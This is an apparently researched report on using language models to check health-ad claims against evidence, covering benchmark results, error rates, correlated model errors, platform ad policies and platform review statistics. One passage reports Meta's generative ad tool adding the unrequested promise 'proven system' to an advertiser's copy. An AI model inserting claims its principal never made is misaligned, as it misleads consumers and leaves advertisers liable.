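A language model can compare an ad with a trial report in seconds and catch many mismatches. It is less reliable at working out what buyers will take an ad to mean, and it can't settle whether a trial is good enough when experts disagree. The claim check in a generation pipeline needs all of these abilities, because it has four tasks:

1. Find every claim in the ad, including the implied ones.
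2. Match each claim to the evidence on file.
3. Decide whether that evidence supports the claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence is good enough.

If software got each of the four tasks right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right for only about 66% of claims (0.9⁴).

Most of the tests described below used models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so current software probably does better. But each test covers only part of judging whether a claim is supported, and none uses American health ads with the seller's evidence attached.

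### Finding the claims

In one of the FTC staff's examples, an ad states that 90% of cardiologists regularly take a vitamin supplement. Software that lists only the stated claims would look for a survey of cardiologists. The staff think the ad also implies that the supplement is good for the heart, a claim that a survey can't support.

Models can make this kind of inference. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) tested a language model on alcohol ads that ran in early 2025. Its *Pulse Report* (2025) includes a mock-up, adapted from a real ad, with the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline". The model flagged the phrase for implying a weight-control benefit, which UK rules don't allow in alcohol advertising, and the ASA's experts agreed. The ASA had given the model the relevant rules, past rulings and the principles its experts use.

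Without that help, models tend to find too few implied meanings. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two models extract the unstated meanings of sentences and asked people to judge the results. People agreed with most of the inferences but consistently added others. The models were more cautious than people about sentences with a rich social context and less cautious about short, factual ones. Ad copy is short, but its writers choose words for what they suggest, so it may be more like the socially rich sentences.

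Some sellers also disguise their claims. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese shopping sites, for products including weight-loss aids, supplements and treatments said to increase height. Sellers had split up forbidden words, replaced them with words that sound the same, used euphemisms or cropped the pictures. The researchers gave 26 models a set of rules drawn from Chinese advertising law and asked which rules each item broke.

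An answer counted as partly right if it shared at least one label with the experts' final answer. By that measure, the best model scored 55% on text and 59% on images, while human experts working alone scored 69% on both. The test was harder than ordinary ad checking because the team had removed every item that all the models agreed on in an initial screening.

Some of the errors came from the wording of the rules. When the team merged overlapping categories into a single list of 26, the best scores rose to 60% on text and 71% on images. The team also sorted 100 errors made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 79, the model identified the relevant content but did not match it to the right rule.

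Breaking a rule into small questions helps models judge images. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* tests this on ads judged under the UK advertising code. When the researchers simply gave a smaller model the rules, it found about 57% of the violations. They then had a stronger model turn each rule into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the ad contains a character and whether that character appeals strongly to children. With these checks, the smaller model found 70%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that were right, rose from 57 to 75.

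A health advertiser could do the same. The FTC staff describe an ad for an ointment called "Arthricure" that shows an elderly woman with a walker and then the same woman dancing with her husband. Software could check whether the first picture shows a disability and whether the second shows it gone. This works only for implications that someone has thought to write down. The researchers acknowledge that their system applies explicit rules and can't reason by analogy from earlier cases, as lawyers do when an ad implies something in a new way.

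### Matching each claim to evidence

Software has to search for evidence unless a claim comes from a register, where the evidence is already attached. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a common method, in which a search step picks the five most relevant sentences and a language model judges the claim from those alone. For advertising, five sentences may be too few. A search for "weight loss" could easily return the sentence reporting the loss, which is usually in a paper's results, and miss the one in the methods explaining that everyone was on a diet.

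*CLAIM-BENCH*, a test described in *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), comes closer to what an advertiser needs because it requires models to connect claims with evidence across an entire paper. FTC staff also expect advertisers to look beyond the abstract. In one example, an advertiser relies on abstracts linking a nutrient to better memory, and the staff object that an abstract doesn't show whether the researchers tested a comparable formula or had an adequate control group.

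Searching by ingredient can also turn up a sound trial of a different extract. The staff describe several good trials of a plant extract that supports the immune system. The advertiser makes its extract from the same plant by a different method, which gives it a significantly different chemical profile, so the trials alone aren't enough to support the ad. Software could catch the difference only if the company's file included the chemical analysis.

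The software should search the company's own files, not the web. Most of the sources that Microsoft's Copilot cited about supplements were unverified websites. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* notes that even meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about whether glucosamine helps joints. A web search could therefore find support for either answer. A study found only after the ad has run also comes too late to support the claim.

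Relying on the model's memory is worse. Ahmed, Islam and Ansari (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight models to verify 17 claims about medical causes and support their answers with research. The models recognized true claims well, but they often cited invalid articles or evidence and failed to reject unsupported claims. An ad check has to reject unsupported claims and cite valid evidence.

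Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, show how a test can hide this problem. They asked seven models whether the evidence supported 1,975 nutrition and health claims, and the models were right about 97% of the time in English. But the EU or UK had authorised every claim in the set, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%.

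The same models did much worse on 9,088 public-health claims that journalists had checked, with error rates of about 28% to 44%. About 37% of the claims labelled true or false in the source collection were false, so a program that always answered "true" would have been wrong about 37% of the time. The weakest models did worse than that. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and none had any evidence to read.

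### Does the evidence support the claim?

Researchers call this task textual entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. In a claim check, the first text is the trial report and the second is a sentence from the ad.

Many tests use two collections described in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026). SciFact has 1,409 scientific claims written by experts, and HealthVer has 14,330 pairs of claims and evidence based on real health questions. In both, the evidence can support the claim, refute it or be insufficient to decide.

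An "insufficient" verdict means an advertiser can't run the ad, even if the claim is true, whereas a fact-checker can leave the question open. This makes it the most important of the three answers in an ad check. SciFact tests it badly because all its "insufficient" examples have an empty evidence field, so a model can get them right by noticing the blank. HealthVer includes real but inconclusive evidence, which is closer to an advertiser's situation. Sellers usually have a study, but it often falls a little short of the claim.

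A good prompt can help a model notice when the evidence falls short of a claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* instructs its models to use only the evidence supplied and to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers. These instructions would give a model a fair chance of catching an ad that confused micrograms with milligrams, provided both the ad and the evidence gave the dose.

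But an ad can match its evidence word for word and still mislead. Suppose a supplement ad reads:

> In a clinical study, people taking our supplement lost an average of 12 pounds in eight weeks.

The FTC staff's guidance describes a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial in which people who took a weight-loss supplement lost significantly more weight than those who didn't. Both groups also exercised regularly and ate a restricted-calorie diet, so the staff want the ad to make clear that buyers will need to do the same to get similar results. If the ad claimed a loss of 12 pounds in eight weeks, a literal check would find both figures in the trial report and pass the ad, even without that disclosure.

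The figure also exaggerates what the supplement did. If the placebo group lost nine pounds, for example, the supplement added only three.

The literal check fails here because it covers only whether everything in the ad appears in the report. It should also cover whether the ad omits anything from the report that would change the claim's meaning. Software can do this fairly well by listing the trial's conditions, such as diet, exercise, age, dose and duration, and looking for each one in the ad. A person still has to decide which conditions matter, since an ad that listed them all would be unreadable.

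The staff's sports drink example is harder. The drink's website promotes a "clinically tested ingredient" for improving blood flow and increasing endurance. The phrase is literally true if researchers tested the ingredient, even if they found no benefit. The staff say the phrase implies that the test proved the benefits and that the drink itself will provide them.

A claim check should therefore replace the phrase with what buyers will understand and test that instead:

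| What the check tests | What the company's file would need to show |
|---|---|
| Someone tested the ingredient | Any clinical test |
| The ingredient improves blood flow and endurance | A good trial with positive results |
| The drink improves blood flow and endurance | A trial of the drink, or an expert's view that the ingredient trial is enough |

The drink has other ingredients, and the staff advise the company to ask a qualified expert whether the field would generally require a test of the drink itself. Software can detect that the trial tested an ingredient while the ad promotes a drink, but it can't determine whether the difference matters without knowing what else is in the drink and what experts in the field would accept.

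Entailment models can learn to recognize implied meanings. According to *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), models trained on the standard examples struggle to recognize that a text supports what it implies. The researchers built a set of 40,000 statements, each explicit in a short text, implied by it, neutral or contradictory. Models trained on this set learned to tell implied from explicit meanings, and the skill carried over to other subjects. The researchers didn't test advertising, where the best training material would be consumer surveys showing what people understood particular ads to mean.

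### Is the evidence good enough?

Medical researchers already use "risk of bias" checklists to judge studies on matters such as how they chose participants and measured outcomes. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* tests three models on 30 cohort studies, a type of observational research. The models agreed with a panel of three experts on 81% to 83% of the individual judgments. GPT-4o took about 33 seconds per paper, 97% less time than the comparison method.

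Each study required eight judgments. If errors were independent, a model with 82% accuracy would get all eight right for only about one study in five. Errors probably cluster in the difficult papers, so the real share would be higher, but a company still shouldn't treat one model's appraisal as final.

People often disagree about these judgments too. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a study of experienced reviewers who used the main checklist for randomized trials. Their kappa was 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that matched one reviewer perfectly would therefore often disagree with another.

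Software is more useful for finding clear defects. It can report whether a study had a control group, how many people took part, how long it lasted and whether the researchers compared the groups' results. Those checks would be enough to flag TruHeight's six-month study of 32 participants. They wouldn't catch a problem like POM Wonderful's if the company supplied only its favorable study, because the software can't assess trials it isn't given.

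### What a good check leaves behind

In the earlier example, a company generates 10,000 versions of a multivitamin ad, and 200 of them contain an unsupported claim. Suppose the company now runs a check that catches 90% of the unsupported ads and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- It catches 180 of the 200 bad ads and misses 20.
- It blocks 490 of the 9,800 good ads.
- It flags 670 ads in total, and 180 of those flags (27%) are right.

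The check cuts the share of published ads that are bad from 2% to about 0.2%. But an employee who reads the flagged ads will find nearly three false alarms for each real problem, and may start approving flagged ads without much thought.

The ASA's trial had similar results. Its model assessed nearly 6,000 ads against the alcohol rules, and experts reviewed every ad it flagged. About 40% of the flags were right, and the ASA estimates that the model caught about 65% of the problem ads. If about 4% of the ads had possible problems, as the report's overall figures suggest, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the acceptable ones. That is close to the 5% in the invented example, but 65% is much lower than the example's 90%. At 65%, the vitamin company would publish 70 unsupported ads instead of 20.

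A second check can make the system stricter or make its flags more accurate, depending on how the company combines the two checks. The table's figures apply when both checks have the same error rates and their errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking an ad | Bad ads published | Good ads blocked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Either of two checks flags it | 2 | 956 | 17% |
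| Both checks flag it | 38 | 25 | 87% |

For a claim that could lead someone to skip medical treatment, the company should block the ad if it fails either check, even if that means losing some good copy, because generating more versions costs almost nothing.

Human review of the 670 flagged ads recovers the 490 good ones and, at two minutes per ad, takes about 22 hours. But reviewers who read only flagged ads won't find any of the 20 bad ads that passed. The company also needs to read a random sample of the ads that passed, as the ASA did to estimate how many problems its model had missed. A sample of 300 would have slightly less than an even chance of including at least one of the 20, so finding no bad ads in it would prove little.

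Repeated rewriting can get an unsupported claim past a check without anyone intending it. If the software rewrites each rejected ad until it passes, and the check has a 10% chance of missing the claim each time, the claim has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. A rejected claim should go to a person or be dropped.

### Why two models can miss the same ad

The figure of two bad ads published assumes that the second check catches 90% of the bad ads that the first one missed. That is unlikely if both checks use the same model. A model that doesn't detect a cold-prevention claim in "winter season" will probably miss it again under a slightly different prompt. If the second check repeated 15 of the first one's 20 mistakes, the company would publish at least 15 bad ads.

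Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. That sounds small, but it adds up across a panel. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

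Ten models voting together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, so a unanimous verdict from such a panel is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models would be.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or architecture, and also when the models are more accurate. A company that checks its ads with the two most accurate models may therefore be using two that misjudge the same ads.

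Switching to a different kind of software may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialized models that only make decisions. The vendor of one specialized model warns that it may read scope and negation too literally. The general models were told to watch for both problems but still made nearly all of the same confident errors. Disputes over health ads are often about scope alone, as when a trial covers people over 65 but the ad addresses everyone.

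Software that looks for disagreement can't find these mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same error leave no contradiction to detect. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors they share. The vitamin company could use a few hundred ads, many with implied claims, that a scientist and an advertising lawyer have labelled.

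The company could also combine a model with ordinary code that compares the dose, formula and age group in the ad with those in the register. The code can't detect implied claims, but it won't repeat the model's errors in interpreting the ad.

### What a score would be worth to a regulator

Suppose the vitamin company gives the FTC a report that its software rated an ad "94% supported". The FTC would still need to know what consumers understood the ad to mean and what evidence experts in the field would accept, and the score doesn't show either.

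The FTC's standard requires qualified experts to evaluate the research, and a model's rating can't replace their evaluation. FTC staff say someone with appropriate expertise should judge whether a study is well designed and its data properly analyzed, and they encourage companies to consult an independent expert. An expert could use software to find weak points in a study but would have to form their own opinion.

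A model's estimate of what buyers will understand is also a poor substitute for asking them. In the Bayer case, a software score probably would not have made up for the government's lack of a consumer survey or expert evidence. When an ad's meaning is clear, the FTC often decides for itself what the ad says, so a score would add little in those cases either.

Even software that labels ads accurately may be measuring something other than illegality. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) makes this point about classifiers trained on people's labels of sponsored content, and cites earlier work in which models did much worse on ambiguous posts. Those posts are the most likely to end up in a legal dispute, so a regulator would want to see the reasons behind a label. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) tests models'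 reasons by having them explain under Dutch law why a post is or isn't an ad, then examining a selection of the explanations by hand.

Scores are much more useful for deciding which ads to investigate. The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system processed more than 60 million ads in 2025 and supported over 30 regulatory projects, including one on prescription weight-loss drugs. The software flags possible breaches, and the ASA's experts decide whether to act. Having 40% of flags turn out to be right is quite good for this purpose, because no human team could read 60 million ads and a false alarm takes up only an expert's time.

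For a company under investigation, the record of how it used the check would probably matter more than any score. Passing a check is no defense to a charge of deception, since the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A pass might help the company argue against refunds or penalties that depend on what it knew, especially if it had tested the software on ads labelled by experts and acted on the results. But if the log shows that the check flagged "clinically proven energy" as unsupported and a manager published the claim anyway, the FTC would have good evidence that the company knew.

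## What do ad platforms require of health advertisers?

An ad that passes a company's own claim check must still pass the platform's ad review, which applies different rules. Meta, Google, TikTok, Amazon and OpenAI mostly limit which health products can appear, who can advertise them, and which phrases and pictures an ad can use. Their published rules don't routinely require a US supplement seller to submit a clinical trial before an ad runs, although Amazon's rules come closest to the FTC's evidence requirements.

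### Products and sellers

Each platform bans ads for some products, whatever the ads say. Google's *Healthcare and medicines* bans ephedra and any supplement with an active drug ingredient. Amazon's *7.0 Restricted Content, Products and Services*, as it stood in January 2026, bans fat burners and testosterone boosters. OpenAI first published rules for ads in ChatGPT in March 2026, and the current version, *Ad policies* (2026), bans diet pills and detox programs.

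Google also bans products that have been "subject to any government or regulatory action or warning". Read literally, this rule could keep TruHeight's supplements off Google even if the company dropped its growth claims and advertised only the vitamin content.

For prescription drugs, the platforms rely on certification of the seller. Meta's *Drugs and Pharmaceuticals* requires online pharmacies and telehealth companies to hold a certificate from LegitScript, a company that vets online health businesses, and then get Meta's authorization. They can target only adults, and only in the United States, Canada or New Zealand. Drug manufacturers don't need the LegitScript certificate and can apply to Meta directly. Google also requires certification. In the United States, TikTok's *Healthcare and Pharmaceuticals* (2025) requires pharmacies to provide a certificate from LegitScript or a similar body,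 and advertisers of prescription drugs to provide proof of approval from a regulator such as the FDA.

Amazon allows telehealth ads only in the ad space it sells on other companies' sites. It allows US ads for a prescription drug only if the FDA has approved the drug for the condition, which would exclude the compounded drugs that MEDVi sells.

A certificate covers the seller, not the wording of its ads, so a certified telehealth company could still run an ad with an invented doctor. Meta also waives authorization for ads that promote telehealth services "generally". An ad that offers an online appointment with a weight-loss doctor but names no drug would apparently not need authorization, even if most appointments end in a prescription.

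Age limits are common. Meta's *Health and Wellness* requires advertisers of supplements and weight-loss products to target adults, TikTok's *Weight Management and Body Image* does the same for weight-loss claims, and OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. These limits apply to the person who sees the ad, not the person who takes the product, so they don't prevent advertisers from addressing parents, as TruHeight did with its slogan "Help your child grow taller!"

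OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Someone who asks ChatGPT which multivitamin is the best value might see a supplement ad, but someone who describes their own depression should not. The original rule also kept ads away from medical advice by default, until OpenAI relaxed it in April 2026.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports an analysis of 50,006 commercial prompts that SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, collected in July 2026. ChatGPT showed an ad on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 25.94% of all prompts. Because these were shopping questions, the figure doesn't show that ads reached people who were discussing an illness.

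### Words and pictures

Meta bans claims to cure, heal or eliminate any of 11 diseases, including diabetes, cancer, autism and Alzheimer's. The ban doesn't cover other diseases or claims about treating or managing symptoms. Arthritis isn't on the list, and neither are depression, anxiety and ADHD, the conditions in the FTC's case against Amare. "Cures arthritis" might still break Meta's separate rule against sensational health claims. *Unrealistic Outcomes*, an earlier Meta policy, described its restrictions as "a narrow and predetermined set of claims".

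Google's and Amazon's rules cover every disease. Amazon doesn't let supplement ads claim that a product treats, cures or reduces the risk of any disease or medical condition. Google bans marketing that implies an unapproved product is safe or effective for preventing, curing or treating a particular ailment. Because Google's ban includes implied claims, it could apply to an ad like the one for Cold Away, a supplement invented by FTC staff, even though that ad never states that the product prevents colds.

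Both rules resemble the FDA's distinction between disease claims and structure/function claims. "Supports immunity" can therefore satisfy them without anyone looking at a study.

Platforms have different rules for weight-loss ads. Amazon's *Sponsored Ads Guidelines and Acceptance Policies*, which governs the paid listings in Amazon's store, bans before-and-after pictures for health products. As of September 2025, it also banned any claim of "weight loss of a specific amount over a defined period of time". Meta lets an ad show a weight-loss supplement's effect on a person and asks that the ad state how long noticeable results take. TikTok doesn't let an ad present a product as the sole solution.

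Meta bans ads that promise a specific result by a set time only if they do so "without disclaimers or qualifiers". A fine-print disclaimer might therefore satisfy Meta, but not the FTC's staff.

Some rules exist to avoid embarrassing shoppers, not to keep ads truthful. Amazon doesn't allow sponsored ads to address the customer directly with words such as "you" or "your". It could therefore reject "Help your child grow taller!" for using "your", even if strong trials supported the claim.

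Google's *Unreliable claims* policy comes closest to the FTC's approach. It bans ads that present an improbable result as the likely one, even if the result is possible. That would cover the FTC staff's example of a truthful testimonial about atypical weight loss. Google may also defer to local regulators' guidelines on health claims and testimonials. But it treats unreliable claims more leniently than licensing violations. It immediately suspends sellers that supply prescription drugs without a prescription, while sellers that make unreliable claims get at least seven days' warning.

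### Who asks for evidence?

In *2.0 Advertising Copy*, Amazon reserves the right to "require factual substantiation for an ad". It holds advertisers fully responsible for the accuracy of their claims. For supplements, it also requires substantiation on every product detail page, where shoppers read about the product and buy it. Amazon's rules don't define substantiation or mention clinical trials, so a seller can't tell from them whether a sentence about "published research" would be enough.

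On other companies' sites, Amazon checks most performance claims only reactively, but it requires substantiation for higher-risk healthcare claims.

Amazon also has outside laboratories test the supplements sold in its store. Intertek, one of the approved testing companies, tells sellers that the tests cover contaminants and claims about contents. In early 2026 Amazon warned sellers that the ingredient weights in their listings must match the Supplement Facts panel on the label, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sellers face March deadline over inflated supplement claims*. Comparing the two could catch a dose error like NBTY's, but it can't show whether the correct dose has any effect.

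OpenAI approves US health advertisers case by case and may ask for proof of licensure or compliance. Its list of categories open to approval includes dietary supplements but not prescription drugs or telehealth. It bans unsubstantiated health claims, and specifically names supplements marketed with unsupported claims "outside major retail channels". It says supplements widely sold through major retailers may be acceptable if the ad makes no medical claims. This distinction is odd, because being sold by a large retailer is evidence of demand rather than of a health benefit. OpenAI's general ban on unfounded claims about outcomes should still apply to supplements wherever they are sold.

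| Platform | Main limit on supplement claims | Prescription drugs and telehealth in the US | Evidence for a supplement claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No cures for 11 listed diseases | LegitScript certificate and Meta's authorization; general telehealth ads exempt | No stated duty |
| Google | No implied prevention or treatment of disease | Certification | No stated duty to submit any; unproven cures banned |
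| TikTok | No product as the sole solution for weight loss | Proof of drug approval; pharmacy certificate | No US entry for supplements |
| Amazon | No treatment, cure or reduced risk of disease | FDA-approved drugs only; telehealth ads only off Amazon | On the product page, and on request |
| OpenAI | No unsubstantiated health claims | Not among the categories open to approval | May ask for proof of compliance |

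### Two ads that get opposite answers

Suppose a supplement seller with no trial runs this ad on Meta:

> Eases the nerve pain of diabetes.

Meta's ban on ads for diabetes cures doesn't apply to this ad, because nerve pain is a symptom of diabetes, not the disease itself. The ad can run unless a reviewer objects on other grounds. It is still illegal under the FTC Act, because the seller has no evidence for its claim.

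Now suppose another seller has a good eight-week trial and wants to run this ad on Amazon:

> In an eight-week trial, people lost four pounds more than a placebo group.

This sentence is close to what the FTC's staff would like to see because it gives the trial's average result, but Amazon's rule for sponsored ads forbids it because it gives an amount and a time period. The seller could instead use "supports healthy weight management", which may satisfy Amazon but gives the shopper much less information.

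A flat ban is practical for Amazon because a true figure and an invented one look the same in an ad, and software can find "four pounds" and "eight weeks" far more easily than a reviewer can assess a trial. The ban stops many false claims with little effort, but it also blocks some true ones. Amazon's rules for ads outside its sponsored listings are looser and forbid only claims of losing two pounds or more a week.

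Amazon's rules are stricter and don't allow a product page to qualify a claim made in the ad. "Improves Joint Flexibility" would break this rule if only the product page said that the trial covered people over 65. The FTC's 1983 warning about misleading headlines is consistent with this rule. But Amazon's smallest phone banners have room for only one line of disclosure, so a seller might have to choose a different claim if the qualifier doesn't fit.

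### When the platform's software changes the ad

The platforms' health rules apply to an ad no matter who or what wrote it. Amazon, for example, holds advertisers responsible for the claims in their ads and makes no exception for wording that its own software produced. It automatically translates some sponsored campaigns, usually within 24 hours of launch. If a translation turned "may help" into "helps", the seller would still be responsible under this rule.

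Another Amazon option chooses products from the seller's page to suit each shopper's search. Headlines in these ads can't mention specific products, and a health claim in a headline must be true of every product in the ad. A company like TruHeight, which tested one of its eleven products, couldn't use that product's result in such a headline.

Meta's Advantage+ Creative can add a promise to an ad. In the Reuters test described in *Bouck*, it added the phrase "proven system" to an investment ad. When Meta introduced its generative ad tools in 2023, it excluded advertisers in health, pharmaceuticals and financial services. The later Reuters test suggests that Meta had lifted the exclusion for financial ads or that its software didn't recognize the ad as financial. A supplement seller therefore shouldn't count on an exclusion to keep AI-generated benefit claims out of its copy. It is safer to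 switch off automatic rewriting or approve each version before it runs, because Meta's software doesn't have the company's claims register.

### Labels and testimonials

TikTok has required labels on realistic AI-generated content since 2023, and in 2024 Meta began adding an "AI info" label to ads made with its own generative tools. Google bans manipulated media that deceives people. OpenAI can remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice, since a user might mistake a supplement ad for the assistant's own health advice.

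Rules about testimonials can restrict AI-generated ads more than labeling rules do. In Australia, TikTok requires an advertiser that uses a testimonial for a medicine or other therapeutic product to prove that it has checked the person's identity and that the person used the product. No advertiser could prove this for an AI-generated patient. TikTok also refuses testimonials there from anyone the advertiser has paid or otherwise rewarded, and from current or former health professionals.

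Amazon lets some ads quote reviews from its customers, but the reviews must be genuine and unpaid, and the advertiser can't even correct the grammar. The reviews also can't mention medical conditions, so an ad can't quote a real customer's account of her arthritis.

### What platforms must publish about ads

Outsiders can check whether ads follow a platform's rules only if they can see the ads. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep a public, searchable archive of their ads. The archive must include the content of each ad, who placed and paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria for targeting it and how many people it reached. The platform must keep each entry for a year after the ad last appears.

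The United States has no equivalent federal law for commercial ads, though some states require records of political ones. Buntz could count MEDVi's active ads because Meta chooses to show current US ads in its Ad Library. Ordinary US ads generally disappear from the library once they stop running, so the MEDVi ads that stopped after Business Insider's questions became much harder to study.

EU law doesn't require platforms to publish an advertiser's evidence for a health claim or to record whether the platform's own software wrote the claim, so a researcher who finds "clinically proven" in the EU's ad archive must still ask the seller for the trial.

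## How well has automated ad review caught unsupported health claims?

Automated review blocks billions of ads a year, but nobody appears to have published the share of unsupported health claims it misses. Outside researchers have found hundreds of thousands of dubious health ads that got through, many of which broke rules that software should be able to enforce. Sellers of women's health products also report frequent rejections of ads that seem legitimate.

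### How review works

When an advertiser submits an ad, the platform's software typically checks the text, the images, the linked web page and the advertiser's account. The checks that need the least computing look for forbidden words and for copies of ads the platform has already rejected. Classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples, then estimate how likely the ad is to break a particular rule. A larger language model may review the doubtful ads, and people decide some of the remaining cases.

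Complaints from users or regulators can trigger another review once the ad is running. Platforms also count each advertiser's violations and suspend accounts that collect too many. At every stage, the platform must decide how sure to be before it acts. Acting on weak suspicion blocks more honest ads, while waiting for near certainty lets more bad ones run.

Having a large model read every ad used to cost too much. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how Google reduced the cost for image ads. They tested the method on Google's policy about nudity and sexual content, not on health claims. It works like this:

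1. Software picks out suspicious images, such as those that resemble known violations or come from accounts with a bad record.
2. It drops duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have a label, then takes a varied sample of the rest.
3. A language model answers a yes-or-no question about each image, for example whether it contains sexually suggestive content.
4. The software copies each answer to near-identical images.
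5. The newly labelled images help it pick suspects for the next round.

The model had to read only about 400,000 of the 400 million images collected over 30 days. Copying its answers doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, and a larger share of its labels were correct. It helped remove more than 15% of the showings of image ads that broke this policy.

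The copying step works better for nudity than for health claims. If one picture contains nudity, a near-copy almost certainly does too. But nearly identical pictures can carry different claims, such as "may help with tiredness" and "cures tiredness", and two sellers can run the same ad when only one has a trial to support the claim.

Google now uses its Gemini models to review many ads as advertisers submit them. By the end of 2025 it was instantly checking most new Responsive Search Ads, a format in which Google combines an advertiser's headlines and descriptions. Google planned to extend these checks to more formats in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. Sharma writes in *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト*, a post on Google's blog, that the models analyze hundreds of billions of signals, including when the advertiser opened the account and how its campaigns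 behave. They also recognize an ad's intent better than the older keyword systems did.

Account signals are good for finding fraud. A week-old account that advertises the same miracle cure under 40 brand names is suspicious whatever claims it makes. But a company like POM Wonderful, which sold real products and had real studies, would show few of these signs even though the studies didn't support its claims.

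### What Google's counts leave out

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and restricted another 4.8 billion, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Restricted ads can generally run only in some places or for some audiences. In the "Healthcare and Medicines" category, Google blocked or removed 87.8 million ads and restricted 119.3 million.

The healthcare figures don't count unsupported claims separately. The category also covers matters such as unlicensed drug sales, and a misleading health claim could instead count as "Misrepresentation", which totaled 421.5 million. Google may also count one ad under several policies.

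Google reports that it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them. Sharma's post presents this as the share of all policy-violating ads that Google identifies in advance. But the 8.3 billion includes only the ads that Google caught, so the percentage would stay the same however many it missed:

| Bad ads Google missed (invented) | Share of caught ads stopped before anyone saw them | Share of all bad ads caught |
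|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 99% | 98.8% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 89.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 99% | 50% |

Even the 99% leaves room for up to 83 million ads that ran before Google removed them.

Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down 36% from 39.2 million in 2024. The company credits greater precision and reports 80% fewer mistaken suspensions, but it does not give the number of mistakes. Fewer attempts by bad advertisers or weaker detection would also have lowered the count.

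Google's safety report doesn't estimate what its automated review misses. Google could estimate this by having experts read a random sample of the ads that passed, as the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, did in its alcohol trial.

### What Meta estimated privately

In November and December 2025 Reuters reported on a cache of internal Meta documents, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Reuters found that the ads reaching users included some for banned medical products. According to another document, Meta showed its users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

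Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give that figure.

Neither estimate is specific to health claims. The more useful finding is that Meta's software had already flagged much of the fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software rated the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher, and it charged higher prices to suspects with lower scores. If the scores are accurate, 1,000 accounts scored at 90% include about 900 fraudsters, and all of them could keep advertising. Banning all 1,000 accounts would also have shut out about 100 honest businesses.

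Meta's rules for repeat offenders were also lenient. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud. Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Stricter enforcement would not have stopped much of the deception, because Meta's rules didn't cover it. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke a policy. The other 112 or so violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Health ads can also mislead without breaking a rule. For example, Meta's ban on diabetes cures doesn't cover a claim to ease the nerve pain that diabetes causes.

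### What researchers found in the ad archives

EU law requires the largest platforms to archive their ads, so researchers can look for health ads that passed review. The nonprofit AI Forensics reported in *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) that it had found more than 46,000 ads on Meta's platforms that promoted unapproved drugs or made deceptive health claims, and that Meta had shown them to European users more than 292 million times since August 2023.

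*Clickbait Cures*, a 2026 audit by the research group Reset Tech, covers 350,549 Facebook ads and 2,073 Google ads from 2023 to 2026 for 390 unregulated supplements. Health authorities in the EU or elsewhere had flagged 20% of the products as illegal or dangerous. The Facebook ads had a combined EU reach of almost 878 million, far more than the EU's population, so the figure must count many people more than once.

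Some of these ads should have been easy to catch. The researchers found 1,221 that urged people with type 2 diabetes to stop taking metformin, a standard treatment, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026). In February 2026, 97 ads in German promised that diabetes would disappear. Meta bans claims to cure diabetes, so a reviewer doesn't need clinical trial evidence to see that an ad like this breaks the rule.

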